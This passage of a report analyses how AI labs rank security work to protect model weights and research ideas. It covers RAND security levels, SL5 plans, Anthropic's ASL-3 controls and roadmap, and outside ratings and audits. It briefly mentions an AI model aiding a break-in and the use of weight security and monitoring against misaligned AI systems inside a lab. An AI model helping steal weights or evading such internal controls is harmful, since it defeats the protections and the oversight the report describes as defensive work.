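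With EPSS, researchers can count how many exploited flaws a given cut-off caught. There appears to be no comparable figure for the security levels, such as the share of OC3 attacks that SL3 systems have stopped. One would be hard to produce because there are few frontier labs, and a lab that hasn't noticed a theft may have good security, good luck or poor monitoring. Red-team tests are a partial substitute, though no test team can reproduce an OC5 operation. RAND's benchmarks include red-teaming from SL2 on, and SL4 adds deliberate attempts to steal the weights.

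EPSS is therefore well supported by measurements of attacks that sensors detect, while RAND covers the thefts a lab is most worried about but without measurements. That matters least at SL1 and SL2, where the experts agreed and most of the protections are also standard practice in other industries.

### Preparing for SL5

In 2024 RAND wrote that SL5 was not yet possible and that developing the missing measures might take around five years. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded in March 2025, wants to give labs the option of reaching SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* lists lab executives, national security leaders, data centre operators and chip providers among the participants.

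The task force's draft standard, by Thiergart and colleagues, describes a network with no connection to the outside world. The systems that need direct access to the weights are in "weight enclaves" within this network. Each enclave is in a single building and runs only code that the lab has tested and cryptographically signed. Transfers too large for the enclave's bandwidth limit must leave on encrypted physical media.

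This network is for training, research and internal use, and the draft doesn't explain how a lab would serve customers from it. The main intended user is a lab close to automating AI research, where Thiergart and colleagues expect a model's value to come increasingly from internal research. In *Security*, a talk about the project, Thiergart (2025) said it was an open problem whether a lab at SL5 could still run its models for users at all. RAND exempts production use from complete isolation, and recommends developing special hardware that would hold the weights and answer queries without releasing them.

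Thiergart and colleagues want AI chips to protect the weights even if an attacker controls the rest of the machine or physically attacks the hardware, which current chips don't do. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, memory isolation depends on a separate processor, and commercial chip makers don't design for physical attacks. New security features take years to develop, so labs have to approach chip makers while a chip's basic design can still change.

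Staff vetting may be harder still. Thiergart and colleagues don't know whether a private company can vet its employees well enough for SL5 without government help. In the talk, Thiergart said US security clearances were too slow for the AI industry, and that the strict compartments typical of government programmes would reduce productivity too much. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national effort to reach SL5.

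The draft concentrates on measures with long lead times. Lead time is a useful basis for setting priorities, and the formula *p* × *h* ÷ *c* omits it. If a secure building takes four years and the lab may need it in 2030, work has to start in 2026, even if urgent patches are waiting. Construction and patching mostly need different staff, so a lab can often do both at once, though both draw on the same budget.

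### Choosing an attacker under the EU code

The European Union's 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary way for companies to comply with the EU's AI Act, also starts from the attacker. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, developers of the most advanced models define a "Security Goal" that specifies which attackers their protections should stop. The goal must cover non-state outside attackers, insiders, and any other attackers the developer expects, taking into account what its models can do or soon will.

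The groups the code names are close to RAND's OC3, which includes criminal syndicates and insiders. The code covers states only as "other expected threat actors", so whether a company has to protect against them depends largely on whether it admits to expecting them. The company must report its security goal to the EU's AI Office and explain how its measures meet that goal. The code mentions RAND's 2024 report as an example of guidance a company can compare itself with.

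An appendix lists the measures, which include patching, a register of every device that stores unreleased weights, background checks on staff with access, and limits on how much data can leave through the interfaces to the model. A company may substitute another measure if it achieves the same objective. The appendix doesn't rank the measures, but a company can phase them in as its model becomes more capable. The security commitment ends when the company publishes or securely deletes the weights, and it doesn't apply to a model less capable than one that anyone can already download.

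### Protecting research ideas as well

In July 2026 RAND extended its framework to "algorithmic insights", such as training methods. A stolen method can be very valuable, since better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identify 44 attack vectors in nine categories and define five "insight security levels", ISL1 to ISL5, using the same five classes of attacker.

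A lab that wants to protect an insight first needs a suitable security level for its weights, partly because stolen weights can reveal some of the methods behind them. The insight levels then add further measures. The most important is compartmentalisation, dividing up information so that few people and machines have the complete idea.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that some insights fit into a few lines of code, a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen. A bandwidth limit doesn't prevent their theft. A lab that wants to protect both its model weights and its insights can't assume that the best order of fixes for one is also best for the other.

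ISL1 and ISL2 are mostly ordinary good practice. ISL3 adds formal data classification and an insider-threat programme. The top two levels would change how researchers work, with isolated facilities, intensive vetting, and restrictions on travel and communication. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect security and productivity to conflict more sharply for insights than for weights. They don't tell labs which level to choose, but say a lab could reasonably choose level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its insights if it thinks attackers are more likely to target the weights.

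### Tedious measures and hard barriers

RAND published its levels before AI could do much of an attacker's work. Anthropic's *Preparing your security program for AI-accelerated offense* (2026), published in April, separates security measures by how they stop an attacker. Some work mainly through "friction", because getting past them is tedious. Anthropic's examples are extra machines that an intruder has to pass through, rate limits, services on unusual network ports, and login codes sent by text message. Others are hard barriers, which should hold even against an attacker with unlimited patience:

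- **Hardware-bound credentials:** Logging in requires a secret key that stays inside a particular device, so a stolen password isn't enough.
- **Expiring tokens:** A program proves its identity with a temporary credential, which soon becomes useless to a thief.
- **Missing network paths:** Two machines that don't need to communicate have no connection between them, which is safer than a connection that is merely hard to find.

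Friction works because people get tired and skilled people are expensive. Suppose, as an invented example, that each attempt to get past a tedious step has a one-in-a-thousand chance of success. A person who gives up after 50 attempts has about a 5% chance of getting through, but an AI agent that makes 5,000 attempts has about a 99% chance. Friction is therefore less useful against an attacker who can easily make many attempts. Extra attempts don't help if each one has no chance of success.

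Anthropic based its advice on which controls its staff had seen hold and which they had seen weaken, but gave no measurements. The reasoning is convincing without them, though real controls don't always fit into one group. An intruder who takes over an employee's laptop may be able to use the laptop's key without copying it. Friction can still be worth having if it makes an attacker conspicuous enough to catch.

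The bandwidth limit in RAND's plans and the draft SL5 standard is a mixture of the two. It is physical, so an attacker can't argue or hack their way past it, but it only delays the theft. At the speed in the earlier example, stealing a terabyte would take about three months, which a patient thief might accept if nobody is watching. At a tenth of that speed it would take about two and a half years, and by then the model would probably be far behind newer ones. RAND's experts argued heatedly about output limits. Some considered them extremely useful and thought they would disrupt little work, while others thought they were ineffective and would seriously disrupt legitimate use.

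### Ordering the work within a level

SL3 adds about 40 measures to those in SL2, ranging from keeping a risk register to implementing an entire NIST standard. RAND doesn't say which to do first. Its interviews couldn't have settled the order, because the experts agreed more about which measures belonged in each level than about which ones provided most of the protection.

*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) offers a ranking based on interviews and a workshop with more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society. Of the priorities scored for importance, a national strategy to deter theft and sabotage by states came first, confidential computing fourth, methods for auditing AI companies seventh, and a tamper-proof hardware module for weights eighth. But these are priorities for the whole field, and a lab's security team can't carry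 out a national deterrence strategy.

The cost-effectiveness ranking put a public library of security tools and guidance first and specifications for top-tier red-teaming second. Three of the paper's contributors work for Irregular, which sells red-teaming and audits, and the paper discloses that its recommendations could expand Irregular's market. RAND had independent reviewers check for bias, but a lab should still want other evidence before putting red-teaming ahead of measures such as removing people's access to the weights.

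Ranking single fixes is difficult for another reason. In the earlier example of a state with three routes to the weights, closing one lowered the chance of theft only from 97% to 91%. Closing a second lowers it to 70%, and closing the third lowers it to zero. The first fix is worth 6 percentage points and the last is worth 70, although all three routes were equally dangerous. In general, if route *i* has a chance *p*ᵢ of success, closing it lowers the chance of theft by:

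*p*ᵢ × ∏ (1 − *p*ⱼ)

where the product covers all the other routes that are still open. A team that scores each fix separately will see little benefit in any of them and may never start, even though the whole set would stop the attacker. It makes more sense to compare complete packages of fixes, which is roughly what a security level is.

By the same arithmetic, a half-finished level may offer little protection against the attacker it is meant to stop. RAND gives the example of a forgotten, less secure copy of the weights, which a thief can take however well the lab guards the main one. The finished half still helps against weaker attackers, who have fewer routes to choose from. Real attackers also risk getting caught each time they try another route, so early fixes help somewhat more than the arithmetic suggests.

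The measures in each level can also go out of date. RAND's scores estimate what each class of attacker could do in 2024, and RAND warned that some might change substantially. If AI gives criminals an ability that only states used to have, the measures against it should move down from SL4 to SL3. A lab that had completed the 2024 version of SL3 would then be less safe from criminals than its level implies. The break-in at OpenAI, carried out with Claude's help, suggests that some of the scores are already too low.

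## What AI labs have disclosed about their own priorities

In its April 2026 guide for other organisations, Anthropic recommends first patching everything on the KEV list, then everything above an EPSS threshold that the organisation chooses. It advises treating a KEV-listed flaw as an emergency if an attacker could reach it over a network. It also recommends patching internet-facing applications within 24 hours of an exploit becoming available, and fixing other vulnerabilities within days.

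### The patching rule

The guide doesn't suggest a threshold, although the choice greatly affects the workload. In the 2024 study by Cyentia and FIRST, lowering the threshold from 0.6 to 0.1 more than doubled the number of fixes. The rule also doesn't account for what a machine stores. Anthropic partly makes up for this by suggesting that a security team have an AI model sort its queue, using information about the organisation's machines to estimate how exposed each one is.

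Copy Fail became public 19 days after the guide came out. The 24-hour deadline covers only internet-facing applications, so the looser "within days" deadline would have applied to a weights server. CISA's listing on 1 May would then have made the flaw an emergency on any machine attackers could reach over a network. The SSVC table would have left the same server in the regular maintenance queue until that listing, so Anthropic's rule is stricter. Neither rule helps until the Linux distribution ships the patch.

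For flaws in an organisation's own code, which have no CVE, the guide ranks by exposure instead. It advises starting with code that handles untrusted input, controls who can log in and what they can do, or is reachable from the internet. Old code is also an early priority because it has often gone unreviewed for years. Anthropic recommends scanning all this code with the kind of model an attacker would use.

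Some of the advice is about removing delays. Anthropic tells organisations to expect about ten times as many reported flaws. It also tells them to decide in advance who can approve an emergency change, because a two-week approval process is itself a security risk. It recommends automatic patching and restarts wherever an outage would be acceptable. This could exclude many systems at a lab, where a restart may interrupt a training run.

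Anthropic says the guide draws on its own findings and security practices, but it doesn't say that its security team ranks its own fixes by KEV and EPSS. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), which describes how Anthropic protects its weights, doesn't mention KEV, EPSS or CVSS. It does mention scanning software dependencies for flaws and aiming to find and treat new risks faster. Anthropic may well follow its own advice, but its public documents don't confirm it. A lab has a reason to keep its exact rule private, since an attacker who knew it could guess which flaws the lab would leave open longest.

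### Which attackers Anthropic plans for

Anthropic has said much more about which attackers it wants to stop. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, calls for stronger protections as models become more dangerous. In May 2025 the company applied its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections for the first time, to Claude Opus 4, because it couldn't rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. ASL-3 isn't the same as RAND's SL3, though the two cover similar attackers.

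| Attacker | Do ASL-3 security measures aim to stop it? |
|---|---|
| Hacktivists, criminals, terrorist groups and corporate spies | Yes |
| State programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques | Yes |
| Employees with no access to systems that process the weights | Yes |
| Employees who have such access, or can request it | No |
| State programmes that specifically target Anthropic | No |
| About ten non-state groups with state-level resources and the ability to build new zero-day attacks | No |

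Anthropic calls the employees in the fourth row "sophisticated insiders", which it defines by access rather than skill. An ordinary engineer who can request temporary access to a system that processes the weights counts as one. RAND's SL3 is meant to stop insiders as well as criminal syndicates, so ASL-3's stated scope is narrower in this respect.

Anthropic has changed its explanation for leaving states out of scope. The 2025 version of the policy excluded state programmes that target the company because Anthropic expected further tests to confirm that the model wouldn't add much to the harm those programmes could already do, which is an argument about *h*, the harm from a theft. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, instead says that defending against such attackers would take security investments beyond what the company had achieved.

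The earlier argument was reasonable for the danger it addressed, because a state with its own weapons programme gains less from a model's help with biology than a novice does. But such a state could still want the weights for hacking or AI research, and the argument weakens as models get better at both. The February explanation doesn't depend on what the model can do or imply that a theft by a state would be harmless.

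Anthropic's August 2026 report kept the same attackers out of scope. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the document, Anthropic says that no frontier developer, itself included, can currently stop sophisticated insiders or states with new chains of zero-days. Anthropic presumably knows less about its competitors' security than its own, but RAND's view in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible supports its claim about them.

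The August report also gives three reasons why protecting weights is getting harder:

- New computing capacity comes from several providers, whose security is not equally mature.
- AI models improve faster than defences do, which helps attackers.
- Legitimate ways to extract a model's abilities are closing, which makes stealing the weights more attractive by comparison.

The last point complicates the division between distillation and theft. If a lab's account checks and query limits make distillation expensive, a rival that can also hack has more reason to try to steal the weights. A lab that tightens those controls should therefore expect *p* to rise for the flaws that lead to its weights, even if the flaws themselves have not changed.

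### The controls Anthropic chose

Anthropic considered six kinds of attack when deciding what to build for ASL-3. Attackers could get in through employees' devices, suppliers, physical intrusion, or cloud systems, and once inside they could gain extra permissions or get the data out. The company then added more than 100 security controls to those it already had. It describes most of them as standard practice at security-conscious companies, but calls its limits on outbound bandwidth more unusual and experimental.

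In 2025 these limits were preliminary. Anthropic hopes to make them tight enough that an intruder would find it very difficult to remove the weights before someone notices. If a model has size *S* and the security team takes time *T* to notice the theft, the limit has to be below *S* ÷ *T*. For example, for a two-terabyte model and a team that needs a week, the limit must be below about 26 megabits per second. If the team needs only a day, the limit can be as high as about 185 megabits per second. (These figures are illustrative, not Anthropic's.) A lab whose researchers need the bandwidth could therefore speed up detection instead of tightening the limit. This calculation is simplified, because a slower transfer may also take longer to notice.

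Anthropic says the limits were useful before they were tight, because staff had to find out how data was leaving the company's systems in order to set them, and this improved their ability to detect and respond to attacks. That is a good reason to start early on a control that takes a long time to finish. Anthropic also describes the limits as a step towards networks with no outside connection, which it thought in 2025 it might eventually need.

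Under two-party control, an employee who needs the weights must log in with a physical security key, give a reason, and get a second person's approval, which expires automatically. This makes it harder for someone with one stolen account to reach the weights. It should also hinder a dishonest employee acting alone, though Anthropic doesn't claim that ASL-3 stops insiders with access.

The February report lists ten notable controls for protecting weights:

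| Control | What it does |
|---|---|
| Outbound bandwidth limits | Make a theft of terabytes slower and easier to detect |
| Two-party approval | Requires a second employee to approve access to weights |
| Software allowlist | Lets employees' devices run only approved programs |
| Hardware security keys | Reduce the risk of password theft through fake login pages |
| Device authorisation | Lets only approved company devices log in to systems that contain weights |
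| Storage restrictions | Stop anyone from saving weights to cloud storage outside the protected area |
| Short sessions | Make holders of privileged cloud accounts log in again every hour |
| Network segmentation | Makes it harder to move from a less sensitive system to a more sensitive one |
| Central monitoring | Collects logs and flags unusual patterns |
| Network source rules | Reject sensitive operations from unapproved locations, even with valid credentials |

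None of the ten controls is a patch, and none requires knowing about a particular flaw in advance. Most limit what an intruder can do with a flaw or a stolen password, so they can help against a zero-day that EPSS has never scored. Patching is still necessary because the controls themselves run on software that can have flaws. According to ai.rud.is, the August report lists the same ten controls, but Anthropic redacted caveats about six of them from the public version. Outsiders therefore can't tell which six have caveats or how complete those six are.

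Anthropic also includes weight security in the August report's section on misaligned AI models, among the measures that can block a model's harmful actions inside the company. An estimate based only on human thieves may therefore understate the value of some fixes to a lab.

Anthropic's current policy is less specific than its 2025 version about which controls it requires. Earlier versions defined ASL-3 by both a goal and a list of controls, and the company found the lists too rigid. The company still aims to be highly protected against most attackers who try to steal the weights, but its security team no longer has to rewrite the policy before replacing a control that AI has weakened. However, outsiders can check whether a company has a listed control far more easily than whether it is "highly protected".

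The 2025 report also shows that 5.2% of Anthropic's employees were in security and related roles at the time. This only just met the ASL-3 commitment, under which 5% to 10% of employees were expected to work on security. The percentage doesn't measure how many fixes those employees complete, but it is one of the few public numbers on how much capacity a lab has for them.

### Many small improvements before extreme isolation

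Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals with target dates, included a plan in February 2026 to start one to three "moonshot" projects, or ambitious research into much stronger security. *Previous goals*, Anthropic's archive of goals it has completed or changed, lists seven candidates for these projects. They included a study of using confidential computing throughout a model's development, continuous vetting of staff in high-risk roles, and a trial of a system that would let even internal researchers use models without handling the weights.

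By April Anthropic had started two projects. The first, taken from the list, was a small prototype of how the company would work under extreme security, with isolated networks, a few limited remote connections and matching physical protection. Anthropic also wanted to learn how much these measures would reduce productivity. The second project was a way to prove which set of weights had produced a given output, which would help detect tampering with a model but wouldn't prevent theft.

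The first phase of the isolation project was an inventory of the necessary components, with rough costs and timelines. Anthropic had planned to finish it by 15 May, but on 5 May the company moved the deadline to 30 September and shifted the resources to a goal called "Leveling up across the board", which covers smaller improvements in many areas of security. Anthropic aims to complete "a strong majority" of these improvements by 1 July 2027.

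Anthropic expected the smaller improvements to do more for safety in the following months than its original plan would have. It also doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years, the period in which it thought powerful AI might arrive. The roadmap also says that security depends on the weakest link, so a company has to get many small things right.

RAND's general advice supports this order, since it recommends mature controls at one level before a lab pays for the next. Thiergart and colleagues want labs to begin the slowest work first, but Anthropic put off some of that work partly because it might not be ready in time. Which approach is better depends on how long the danger lasts. A network that takes four years to build is no use to a lab that needs to keep states out only during the next two years, but if the lab will still need to keep them out in 2030, each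 month of delay now means another month without protection then. Anthropic's postponement was only four and a half months, so it probably did little harm in either case.

The weakest-link argument fits less well with a target of "a strong majority". In an invented example, a lab has 20 independent weaknesses, each of which gives an attacker a 10% chance of reaching the weights. If the attacker can try them all, the chance of success is 88%. Fixing 16 of them lowers it to 34%. But if one of the remaining four gives a 90% chance, the attacker's overall chance is still above 90%. Completing most of the list is therefore valuable only if the lab fixes the most dangerous items first. Anthropic may intend to do so, but the target doesn't require it.

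Anthropic finished the first phase of the isolation project by the new deadline. It reported in October that it had built prototype environments, run real workloads in them to measure the loss of productivity, and examined the systems that would take longest to change. It had given other work priority over the physical security controls in the original plan.

Despite its doubts in May, Anthropic then began putting controls from the inventory into production. It also said it planned to run inference systems (the machines that use a trained model to produce answers) in isolated environments in the near future. The draft SL5 standard doesn't explain how to serve customers from an isolated network, so a working example would be useful to other labs. Anthropic hasn't said whether its isolated systems will serve customers or only its own staff.

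In October it also added platform security and the physical security of data centres to "Leveling up across the board". It said both would matter more as it built its own data centres and ran more "bare-metal" deployments, in which its software runs directly on physical machines without a cloud provider's layer. A cloud provider normally handles much of this security, so a lab that takes over the buildings and machines presumably also takes over many of the provider's fixes, and has to rank them against its existing work. A lab's security ranking can therefore change when its business changes, even if no new flaw or attacker has appeared.

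Another of Anthropic's goals covers the insiders whom ASL-3 leaves out. By 1 January 2027, Anthropic wants to have central records of all its critical AI development activities and to use AI to search them for security threats and worrying behaviour by people or AI systems. This could reveal misuse by an employee with legitimate access, which patching can't prevent.

Anthropic considers it plausible that, as soon as early 2027, its models could fully automate or dramatically speed up the work of large teams of top researchers. It expects to have met most of its roadmap goals by then. But "Leveling up across the board", its main programme for hardening internal systems, isn't due until July and isn't among the examples it gives of goals it expects to meet in time. If such models arrive that early, some planned fixes could come after the weights have become much more valuable to a thief.

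Anthropic can change the goals in its roadmap, and promises only to try not to make them less ambitious in response to its own failure to carry them out. It redacts parts of the roadmap to keep attackers from learning about its current protections. All full-time employees, the board and the trust that helps govern the company can read the complete version.

### Offices and staff at OpenAI and Meta

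Some public information about other labs concerns buildings and people. According to Constantin's summary of the Financial Times investigation into espionage, OpenAI uses turnstiles and "tented spaces" to close off parts of its offices, and keeps private meeting rooms in a separate area from public ones, with different access rules. Meta's Superintelligence Lab has a building that other staff can't enter, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit.

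The labs have also hired people with experience of espionage. OpenAI has recruited from the CIA, and in August 2025 it appointed Aristedes Mahairas, who had spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, to lead its corporate security. Its board includes Paul Nakasone, a former head of the US National Security Agency. Anthropic has recruited from the US intelligence community for jobs monitoring risks from its own staff, and says it uses strict vetting, access controls and insider-risk monitoring.

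These measures address some of the human and physical routes in RAND's list. They suggest that the companies take spies seriously, but do not show how the companies divide money and staff between this work and software fixes. The account of the offices relies on anonymous sources, and a closed building may protect research ideas more than weights, which are usually in a data centre elsewhere.

### The December ratings

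On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security reviews had placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below RAND's SL3, a level meant to stop criminal syndicates but not capable states. The newspaper got the ratings from two people familiar with the matter, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026). Reuters couldn't independently verify the report.

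Brianna Rosen, who used to work for the US National Security Council and has researched the two labs' security, told the newspaper that the labs were "not even fully at Rand SL-3". Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, said the labs' spending on security didn't match what they say about the risks, and that governments should require them to do more.

Anthropic disputed how the report characterised the assessments, saying that RAND had carried them out without access to the company's internal systems. This is a serious limitation because many of the SL3 measures, such as the software through which staff use the weights, can't be seen from outside. A reviewer without access could miss a control that the company keeps secret, or credit one that exists on paper but doesn't work. The distinction between "at" and "just below" SL3 is therefore unreliable.

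The broader conclusion is easier to accept, at least for Anthropic. Anthropic says in its reports that ASL-3 isn't meant to stop states that target the company, so it can't claim SL4. It says that ASL-3 also excludes insiders with access to the weights, whom a complete SL3 system would have to deal with. The ratings roughly match Anthropic's statements about its security, although those statements describe what its protections are designed to do, and a rating is supposed to reflect whether they work.

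EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (2026) notes that the rating applies to the labs, not to their models. In February, Anthropic kept its weaker models, such as Claude Haiku 4.5, outside ASL-3, so a single company-wide rating may not describe how well its most capable model is protected.

If the ratings are about right, neither company is ready for a state-level attacker. Under RAND's advice, both should still finish SL3 before spending heavily on SL4, except on urgent measures such as confidential computing.

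### Outside audits

The day before the Financial Times report, the White House said that six companies had made voluntary commitments to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) names them as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

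These companies have had their security audited before. Anthropic said in its 2025 report that outside auditors had already reviewed its initial ASL-3 design and suggested important improvements, and that it has a process for ranking and fixing what auditors find. Its certifications under general security standards also required audits. None of these audits produced a public rating on RAND's scale.

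The new auditors could help resolve the dispute over the December ratings if they examine weight security and get the internal access that Anthropic says RAND lacked. They could check, for instance, whether two-party approval covers every copy of the weights and how long the most urgent fixes take. However, the companies are due to hire them a month before the minimum standards arrive, so the first auditors may have to start without a common measure. If each auditor chooses its own, the labs' results will be hard to compare.
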